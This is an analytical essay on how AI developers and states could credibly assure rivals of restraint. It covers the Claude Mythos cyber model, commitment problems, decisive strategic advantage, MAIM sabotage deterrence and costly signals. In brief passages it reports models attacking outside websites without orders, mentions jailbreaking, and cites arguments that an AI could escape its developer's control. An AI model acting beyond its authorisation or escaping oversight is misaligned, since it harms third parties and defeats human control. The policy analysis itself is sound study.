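# Credible assurances from powerful AI developers to rivals and the public

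## What an assurance is and who needs to hear it

In the politics of advanced AI, an assurance is a developer's promise not to use a capability to harm the listener. Its purpose is to get the listener, who might otherwise sabotage the capability, race to match it or pass laws against it, to tolerate it. "Developer" here includes both the companies that build AI systems and the governments that own, direct or buy from those companies. Much of the thinking on assurances comes from the study of war and arms control, where states have long had to persuade one another to tolerate new weapons.

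China's reaction to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a recent case. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could hack well enough to threaten computer security worldwide. The company kept the model from the public. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that it shared a limited version with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase for "defensive security work", while Anthropic's models remained officially unavailable in China. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that officials in Beijing see Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resent having no access to it even for ordinary use. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos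 and a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

If Anthropic and the US government both wanted to reassure Chen, they would have to tell him that no American agency or firm with access will use Mythos to attack Chinese power grids, and that nobody will steal it from those firms. They would also have to tell him that all this will hold for the next model and under the next president. Chen would learn very little from these statements, because an American government that fully intended to use Mythos against China would say the same things to keep Chinese officials calm for as long as possible.

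On 2 December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told US agencies of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They may well be right, but part of the NSA's job is to read other countries' messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies in the US and elsewhere store encrypted data today in the hope of reading it later. A foreign ministry hearing this assurance has to trust both that the danger is small and that those who heard about the discoveries first are not using them.

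### Threats, guarantees and safety claims

An assurance is a promise not to harm the listener. A threat to harm someone if they disobey depends on such a promise, because if they expect to be harmed either way, they have no reason to comply.

A security guarantee is a pledge by one state to another, either not to attack it (a negative guarantee) or to help it if someone else attacks (a positive guarantee). Such a pledge can serve as an assurance, but a company cannot give a security guarantee because it has no army. Confusingly, nuclear diplomats often call these pledges "security assurances".

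A technical safety claim rules out accidents, in which a system malfunctions or slips out of its operators' control. A model that broke into foreign networks only when its owner asked would satisfy that claim and still be a weapon. A developer's good intentions are not enough either if its systems act without orders. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* mentions such incidents from summer 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outside websites.

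The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, found "safety" too narrow a word for this reason and settled on "benignness". A benign developer is one that poses no significant danger to third parties. It has shown as much, on his definition, when outsiders have high confidence in four things:

1. The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that thieves could steal it and cause one.
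2. Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate.
4. It has no current plan to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs of the change early enough to act.

Only the fourth condition concerns intentions, and for this Brundage asks only for warning of a change, not proof that a developer will stay benign forever. That is sensible, though a warning is useful only while the listener can still act on it. Even so, Brundage judged, before the American election of 2024, that no pre-release testing in the industry had come close to meeting the standard as a whole. One obstacle is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can do harmless and harmful work. Another is that the information that would prove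 a developer benign may also reveal its trade secrets or compromise its security or its users' privacy.

Brundage deliberately leaves economic harm out of his definition because he thinks including it would make the definition too broad to use. Workers may still have good reason to see AI as a threat to their livelihoods, and one country may fear that another's AI will let it win every market. The exclusion is reasonable as drafting, but a government could believe all four statements about a foreign developer and still not be reassured, because it expects to end up poor and dependent.

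### Decisive advantage, restraint and the security dilemma

The most extreme fear, well beyond hacking, is that AI will give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure the outcomes it prefers against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what the United States could do if its rivals came to believe that it was about to gain such an advantage through AI. Nobody knows whether this is possible. To gain such an advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require a lot of technology that does not exist. These doubts matter less for reassurance than one would hope, because a government acts on what it believes about its rival and may not wait for the technical question to be settled.

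It may take preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a rival before the rival becomes too strong. Analysts disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage.

Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten a rival's survival even with the power to do so. A restrained leader may still spy, impose sanctions and outgrow everyone else. It also keeps its power. Giving that up would be a different policy, for example keeping capabilities in balance or never building the most powerful systems. Because a restrained leader could still threaten its rivals, it needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because they can see that keeping it will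 still be the promiser's best or only option when the time comes. Sincerity today is not enough, because the listener is trying to work out what the leader will want to do later.

The underlying problem is what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. A state arms to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot see its motives and have to plan for the worst, so they arm too, which the first state takes as evidence that it was right to worry. Everyone ends up less safe, even if nobody wanted to attack. The dilemma is worst when the same equipment serves for both attack and defence. AI that finds flaws in software is a particularly clear example, because anyone who can find a flaw in order to patch it can also exploit it. Anthropic's partners received Mythos for defence, while Chinese officials saw a weapon, and both were correct about what it could do.

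Americans have the same fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better. So Beijing has reason to fear the same lead that Americans want as room to slow down.

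### Why rivals read a company's AI as its government's

Patell and Guest offer three reasons why a Chinese official might treat a model from Anthropic, a private firm, as an American weapon. First, the US government can buy the capability, and it has started to. In 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, government and companies may grow closer as the technology becomes more important. Third, rivals may believe that one of these things has happened even if neither has.

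Patell and Guest support this last point with the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go. They quote a 2025 dissertation by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power and saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities". *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017), an account from the time, is consistent with this. It describes how the Chinese military held high-level seminars after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and how its strategists took the match as proof that AI could one day help to command in war. Kania's evidence supports less than Xiao's, since an army can learn from a foreign program without supposing that a foreign government is behind it. Still, if a program that plays a board game led military strategists to think about command in war, they are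 very unlikely to see a model that writes working cyberattacks as just a commercial product.

American analysts say much the same about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a US assessment of Chinese AI, says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* interprets Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as requiring technology firms to cooperate with the army and the security services.

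The events of June 2026 made the American version of the suspicion harder to dismiss. According to Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, the US government directed Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, citing worries about "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Anthropic disabled both models, even though it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and has gone to court over a ban on federal agencies using its tools. A foreign government can reasonably infer that Anthropic's promises, however sincere, hold only as long as the US government lets the company keep them. An assurance about a company's AI therefore needs the government's backing, or an arrangement that the government cannot easily override.

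### Four audiences

Rival states fear domination, and if nobody reassures them they can retaliate, race or strike. Sanctions are a mild response, and Chinese officials have already been drafting them against American AI firms in case Washington moves first, according to The Next Web. These would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China. But a rival whose mild options have no effect must either put up with the danger or do something drastic. Patell and Guest think that a government that feared for its country's survival might accept even the risk of nuclear escalation. Short of that, it might develop its own AI recklessly to keep up.

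States that depend on the leader's technology worry instead that someone will switch it off. The June order cut them off without warning. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, one of the two models. European politicians spoke of a "kill switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

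Christakis objects that the order may have been a legitimate security measure, or a clumsy one, and that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against allies. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its software is no better off because the government meant no harm. The allies learned that their access can be cut off and that they have no say in the decision. Brundage had anticipated this problem when he wrote that a country could not yet prove it would keep a promise of long-term access to AI in the cloud.

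Dependent states can respond by going elsewhere, but only slowly. On 3 June, just before the cut-off, the European Commission had proposed a package of laws that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to draw some €422 billion into chips, cloud computing and AI over a decade. Nolan cautions that the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from, that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement, and that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Europe's threat to go elsewhere is therefore weak for the next few years, but over a longer period this kind of threat can lose a leader its customers.

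Competing companies fear being overtaken. Anthropic left OpenAI out of its group of Mythos partners, and OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind in building a comparable model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. A firm in that position can skimp on testing to close the gap. Brundage expects firms to do this when they cannot tell whether their competitors are being careful. He expects the reverse when they can, since caution is less of a disadvantage when everyone else is cautious too. There is little evidence for the second expectation. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, reduced the hacking abilities of recent models, and American firms had been restricting their own most capable systems for months. But the Chinese firms acted after their government proposed to ban exports of AI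 that can attack critical infrastructure, so fear of the regulator explains their behaviour at least as well as confidence in their rivals. A competitor can also take the business that the leader turns away. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to Mythos without success, while OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model.

The public at home worries about accidents and about abuse of power, including by its own government. Brundage notes that citizens may want evidence that the state's use of AI respects their privacy. Stricter government control may only change whom people have to worry about. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and limited releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Citizens can vote, sue, refuse to buy, and press legislators for rules far stricter than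 the developer would have chosen.

These audiences want different things, so a step that calms one can alarm another, and a developer that claims to have reassured everyone has probably addressed only one audience. Limiting Mythos to a small group of mostly American firms made criminal misuse less likely, which ought to please the public. But it also excluded the European Commission and OpenAI, and gave Chinese officials a grievance.

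### What the leader gains

Patell and Guest argue that reassuring a rival benefits the United States, though some Americans will see it as a concession. A preventive war against a country of comparable strength would be ruinous even for the winner, and restraint makes sense as long as the ability to destroy a rival is not worth the risk of such a war. American planners reasoned similarly at several points in the Cold War, when they shaped the nuclear arsenal to promote stability even though this somewhat reduced their chances of winning a nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

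Assurances also bring less dramatic gains. Developers that trust one another to be careful have more time to test their systems. Allies who expect continued access have less reason to build substitutes. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that unilateral control of the kind seen in June could give the United States more leverage in the short term but lose it allies in the long term.

A leader may still decide against reassuring its rivals. Brundage concedes that a military may prefer to be feared, since fear deters, and that a convincing assurance may require a leader to give up freedom of action it wants to keep. But a leader that does want to reassure may have less to prove than the worst case suggests. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it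 would use one to destroy anybody. The rival only has to be confident enough in American goodwill that waiting looks better than attacking, and if it expects to catch up eventually, that confidence needs to last only until it does.

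## Why a promise of future restraint is hard to believe

Good spies could tell Beijing whether an American president is sincere in promising restraint, but they couldn't tell it what a later president would do with far more power and much less to fear. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even between states that have no secrets from each other. In this section, the leader in AI is a state, usually the United States, because the theory deals with states. A company that changes its owners or board poses a similar problem.

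### How a shift in power leads to war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of it would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gave two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. They have private information and incentives to lie about it, and they may be unable to bind themselves to keep a bargain.

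Words alone are weak evidence of intentions because the speaker has an incentive to lie. Fearon imagined a state announcing how hard it would fight to an opponent that would demand less if the announcement were fierce. Every state, however timid, would then make the fiercest announcement it could, so the opponent would learn nothing. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where Germany's secretary of state already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Assurances have a similar weakness, since someone who planned no restraint would still promise it. This is why Chen would learn so little from American promises about Mythos.

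Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumed that both sides know everything about each other, so lying plays no part. He found that they may still fight if power is about to shift.

Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year for ten years. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, leaving 800. If it attacks now, it can expect 70% of that, or 560. If the weaker state instead offers it 60 a year, the stronger state gets 600 and the weaker one keeps 400, compared with the 240 it could expect from a war, so both prefer the deal.

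Now suppose both states know that after the first year the weaker one will be so strong that its neighbour would win only one war in ten. From then on, the neighbour could expect 8 a year from fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to give it more than that. If the neighbour waits, it can get at most the whole yield of the first year and 8 a year afterwards, or 172 in all. So it attacks while attacking is still worth 560. The rising state would willingly promise 60 a year for the whole decade, but nothing would make it keep that promise. In Powell's words, after a large and rapid enough shift the rising side is "certain to want to renege".

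The problem depends on how quickly power shifts. If the declining state's chance of victory fell only from 70% to 65% in the first year, it could still expect 468 from a war over the remaining nine years. The rising state would then need to hand over 92 from the first year's yield to make waiting as good as fighting, and it could do so immediately. If the decline continued at this pace, the rising state could do the same in each later year. A state that rises slowly can therefore buy off its neighbour as it goes, without asking for much trust, while one that rises suddenly has to ask its neighbour to trust a promise about the distant future that it will want to break.

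Better information does not always reassure rivals. Powell's example is the 1930s, when Britain and France did not know how much Hitler wanted and made one concession after another in the hope of satisfying him. War came as they grew surer of his aims. A few days before it began, Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east that he could not see "any way of accommodating him". Similarly, if a leader in AI opens its laboratories to inspection and its rivals find that it is about to gain overwhelming power, with nothing to hold it back afterwards, they have more reason to act than when they were guessing.

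In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise the good objection that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. A rising state that survives a preventive war may keep rising. Similarly, a country whose AI data centres have burned down can rebuild them, and will probably be less inclined to restraint than before. Even so, the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems.

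### Two difficulties for a leader in AI

Patell and Guest think that the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage makes ordinary promises weaker in two ways.

One reason is the power-shift problem, in which the costs and incentives that bind the leader today may be too small to bind it once it is dominant. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit $100 billion if it ever used AI to threaten China's survival. That is a large sum now, but a future government could easily afford to lose it if powerful AI made the American economy many times larger. Past good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence as power shifts. The United States may respect other countries' sovereignty today partly because they can make trouble for it, and its record under those conditions is weak evidence of what it would do if they no longer could.

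The other reason is the type-shift problem, that a restrained leader may later become aggressive. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden character, here whether the leader is restrained or aggressive, and standard signalling models treat it as fixed. But governments lose elections and officials change their minds. A rival may even expect American leaders to grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so officials' past conduct offers little evidence against that expectation.

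Small doubts about future governments add up. If Beijing fully trusted today's American government but gave each new one a 10% chance of turning aggressive, it would see about a 27% chance that at least one of the next three would do so.

In principle, a large enough penalty would deal with both problems, because it would restrain even an aggressive and dominant government. But the penalty would have to outweigh everything such a government hoped to gain from dominance, and a country would be very reluctant to risk that much.

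### How much risk a rival will tolerate

Patell and Guest derive the highest probability of domination that a rival will accept before it attacks. The rival loses c if it fights a preventive war. If it waits, it loses nothing if the leader stays restrained and V if the leader dominates it. If the probability of domination is p, the rival's expected loss from waiting is pV. It holds off only while this is no greater than c, so p must be at most c/V.

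In their model the leader is certain to gain the advantage, and p is only the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive by then. The comparison also works if p is the overall chance of domination, allowing for the rival's doubts about whether anyone can gain such an advantage and who will get it first. Suppose c is 20 and V is 100, so the rival tolerates a risk of up to 20%. The table shows what the rival does under three sets of beliefs, using illustrative numbers.

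| The rival believes that | Advantage is possible | Leader gets it first | Leader uses it to dominate | Overall risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything is in doubt | 50% | 50% | 60% | 15% | It holds off |
| the advantage is possible | 100% | 50% | 60% | 30% | It acts unless an assurance cuts the 60% to 40% |
| the leader is sure to get it | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | It acts unless an assurance cuts the 60% to 20% |

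In the top row, the rival distrusts the leader but does nothing because it doubts the technology. In the bottom row, it trusts the leader at least as much, but only a drastic improvement in trust would keep the peace. A promise of restraint can change only the rival's estimate of how the leader would use its advantage. The other estimates depend on AI progress and rise as the leader gets closer to that advantage. So the promise has to raise trust the most late in the race, when the power-shift problem makes it least believable.

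The threshold also depends on the kind of preventive action the rival is considering. Patell and Guest's model assumes that a preventive war ends the danger. If the war had only a one-in-three chance of doing so, the rival would suffer the losses of war and probably remain exposed, so it would tolerate three times as much risk, up to 60%. With quiet sabotage by hackers, it might lose only 2 instead of 20. If the sabotage were sure to work, the rival would tolerate a risk of no more than 2%, but if it had a one-in-ten chance of working, the rival would tolerate up to 20%. A leader that has persuaded its rivals not to go to war may therefore still face attacks on its data centres if the rivals think the attacks would work and cause them little loss.

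Nobody can measure c or V, and no cabinet will decide whether to go to war by calculating their ratio. But war with a nuclear power also threatens national survival, so anyone who considers survival too valuable to risk must treat c as enormous, as well as V.

### The case that no assurance can suffice

Some writers believe that no promise could meet such a threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the original case, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended it against critics. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

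1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state. Its AI might locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or design a missile defence that works. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.
2. A small lead could grow into this position quickly. The means would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, a decade of it would fit into a year.
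3. No rival could trust the leader not to use such power. Russia, Hendrycks and Khoja write, "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use.
4. Rivals would therefore sabotage the leader's project before it succeeded, and they have the means to do so.

A promise of restraint may not reassure even a rival that trusts the leader to keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that started a full-speed recursion would very probably lose control of the result. The promise covers only what the leader intends to do, and an AI that had escaped the leader's control would not be bound by those intentions. A rival that fears this also needs evidence about safety.

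The claim about trust is central but gets surprisingly little support. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build trust by showing restraint. The claim is also stated in absolute terms, though a rival only has to trust the leader enough to stay below its threshold. That much trust may still be out of reach if the other claims hold in full, but much less is needed if they are doubtful.

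### How decisive a lead would be

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026) that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps rather than a sudden leap, and at different times in different fields. In his view, some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for greater intelligence to yield proportionate gains. Even where AI makes a discovery, people have to validate it and factories have to make the product, which can take years. So there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on all the others.

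If he is right, the commitment problem becomes much easier, because slow shifts in power give rivals time to adjust and the leader time to make concessions it can deliver immediately. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, add that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could make a gap of months insurmountable. They say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no state can base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

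That is a fair reply as far as perceptions go, and Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality. He reports that as of February, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not think a moment of profound disadvantage was approaching and thought that using AI mattered as much as having the best model. By September, China's minister of state security was naming American models as risks to critical infrastructure. Fear of hacking is very different from fear of subjugation, but it shows that a calm assessment may not last.

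Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal. A state can keep its launch systems off every outside network, and even an attack with swarms of tiny drones would probably miss dozens of warheads. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the leader would almost certainly win, from an overwhelming one, with which it would win with almost no loss to itself. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, it might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from its economic boom, end profitable trade and put some American cities at risk. Its own interests would then support a promise of restraint. The power-shift problem is at its worst only when the leader can dominate a rival with almost no loss to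 itself.

### What China would believe

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. American laboratories are probably too poorly defended to keep their progress secret from Chinese spies. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can ever lead to superintelligence. Delaney also notes that forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than stealing the plans for it.

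This scepticism keeps Beijing's estimate of the danger low, and while it lasts, peace hardly depends on American promises. But if something suddenly changed Chinese minds, the estimate could jump from the top row of the table to the bottom one within weeks, and no government can build trust that fast. A leader therefore probably has to start building trust before its rivals become frightened.

Delaney is nearly as pessimistic about the promises themselves as Hendrycks and Khoja. The United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything it could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. The one possibility he mentions is building the restriction into the AI systems themselves, which the United States may be reluctant to do. Still, he thinks credible commitments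 could help "on the margin". If China is near its threshold, even a small effect could change its decision.

Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, have also questioned whether powerful states have the foresight to consider drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. This reply is convincing about preparations, but less convincing about whether a state would attack a nuclear power, because political leaders would have to make that decision and live with the consequences.

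### States that accepted a rival's rise

The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and four did not.

Yet states have also accepted very large losses of relative power. Britain let the United States overtake it as the world's leading power. The British, French and Dutch empires broke up after 1945, in many places, though not all, without a major war. The Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution between 1989 and 1991.

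The nuclear cases resemble the AI case more closely. For four years after 1945 the United States alone had the atomic bomb, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they let China get the bomb too.

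States have been much more willing to attack weaker countries. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking them carried little risk. The pattern fits the threshold fairly well, though the United States held back from attacking China in the early 1960s, when China had no nuclear weapons either.

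These precedents are only partly encouraging, because none of the governments involved believed it was about to lose everything permanently to an enemy it could still stop. Britain did not expect the United States to destroy it. The Soviet bomb ended the American nuclear monopoly but did not enable Moscow to dictate terms to Washington. The Soviet leadership later gave way mainly to pressure from its own citizens and republics, not to a rival about to conquer it. Some of the acquiescence may also have been due to ignorance, since the first Soviet nuclear test came sooner than the Americans had expected.

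Burdette and three colleagues conclude in a 2025 article, cited by Patell and Guest, that AI could cause the next big war in six ways but "probably won't". The record of the nuclear age gives that view some support, but it doesn't show how a nuclear power would behave if it became convinced that its deterrent was about to stop working.

### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states rely on threats if trust is impossible. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that sought dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable its project before it was finished. Rivals would start with espionage, then covertly tamper with the training of AI models, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues believe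 that the great powers are already in this situation and only need to keep it stable. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build their data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the two superpowers limited missile defences in the treaty of 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

Mazarr does not find MAIM's threat credible. He argues that, without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. The attacker would also have to start a war based on uncertain intelligence, with no obvious threshold for when to act. He considers the Cold War comparison backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead.

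Hendrycks and Khoja answered earlier versions of several of these points in September 2025. The most advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These facts are good evidence that a rival could delay an American project. Stopping one permanently is much harder, and a delay helps the rival only if it uses the time to catch up or negotiate.

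Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Unlike a power grid failure, though, the automation of research inside a company is gradual and mostly hidden. Delaney points out that the United States could expand its projects in steps too small to justify an attack individually. Abecassis fears that recursive AI improvement could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

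Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the more basic doubt that the threat of sabotage may deter nobody. A state that halts its project out of fear loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even then the threat is useful, because it pushes the state towards less dangerous methods and forces it to spend money on protection. They add that if the state fortifies its data centres and refuses all talks, its rivals will have ample proof of its hostile intentions.

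This last point is weak. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, China should take this defensive policy as evidence of a bid for dominance, which is the security dilemma again. They are more convincing when they say that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Even so, a declared policy of sabotage might make leaders quicker to act on a false alarm.

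Delaney puts the chance that MAIM works at about 25%. He gets this by multiplying three estimates: a 70% chance that China expects to lose its power, a 60% chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The calculation treats these as largely independent, although Delaney says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back. The figure is one analyst's judgement, but he takes the argument seriously, and his estimate implies that MAIM alone would probably fail.

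MAIM does not remove the need for assurances either. A threat of sabotage gives the United States a reason to stop only if stopping would keep its data centres safe, so China would have to promise not to sabotage them if it did. China would also have to persuade Washington that it was not racing ahead in the meantime, and Delaney expects China would need to limit its own AI development to get a deal. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Both governments would therefore still have to make promises about their future conduct, and each would want to check the other's.

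## Which costly signals can show restraint

If an American president promised China restraint in a speech, game theorists would call the promise cheap talk, because making it costs the president nothing, whether or not it is sincere. To give the promise more weight, the president has to attach a cost to it. A costly signal is an act that either carries a cost, which makes it more informative than words, or changes what the sender will want to do later. The leader here is again a state, though a company could send many of the same signals.

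Verbal assurances have some value even when nothing backs them up. Patell and Guest point out that officials who stress the same goals year after year give at least weak evidence of what those goals are. Talks can also draw a rival's attention to gains it would share, such as progress against diseases, and they give both governments a place to negotiate something stronger. Regular meetings help a little when governments change, because each new government has to repeat the promise or visibly drop it. But a rival knows that diplomats say what suits them, and if Beijing didn't believe American officials, they might not find out until an attack.

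Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that words carry more information when states are threatening each other than when they are offering reassurance. A state with several disputes benefits from admitting which one it cares about most, because claiming to care equally about all of them would weaken its case on that one. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its stand over Berlin easier to believe. But a state that wants to reassure has an incentive to attribute every alarming act to aims the listener doesn't mind. Just after the Second World War, when the Soviet Union was trying to avoid American containment, it blamed its conduct in Eastern Europe on insecurity and temporary military needs. If Washington told Beijing that a huge new data centre was for medical research, Beijing could not tell from the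 words whether this was true.

### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, tying one's hands and sinking costs. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, added installment costs and reducible costs in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The four kinds differ in when the leader incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

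| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does its conduct change the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's survival, and would lose support by doing so |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The government spends $10 billion on a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities |
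| Installment cost | Later, often in regular amounts | No | The government commits itself to paying every year for foreign inspectors at its data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | The government deposits money abroad and gets it back if it leaves its rivals alone |

Quek's examples are military. If a state builds a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A state that builds bomb shelters pays at once, but it recovers some of the cost if war comes, because fewer of its people die. Shelters therefore signal a willingness to fight. Patell and Guest apply the idea to restraint instead, so that a leader recovers its costs by not exploiting its advantage.

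*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples of tying hands include national policy statements on AI and votes in international bodies. CSET defines costly signals in general as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The difference determines whether a signal from a leader that is about to become dominant can work.

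### Why an aggressive leader can copy a sacrifice

Patell and Guest study these costs in a game with three moves. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. The leader chooses a signal, and the rival sees it and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and then either dominates the rival or leaves it alone.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war. Domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. If the leader leaves the rival alone, neither side gains or loses anything. Suppose also that the rival is frightened enough to attack any leader that sends no signal.

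| What happens | Result for a restrained leader | Result for an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leader sends no signal and the rival attacks | −20 | −20 |
| The leader sinks 15 and the rival waits | −15 | 35, by dominating |
| The leader sinks 30 and the rival waits | −30 | 20, by dominating |
| The leader accepts a penalty of 30 for dominating and the rival waits | 0 | 20, by dominating |
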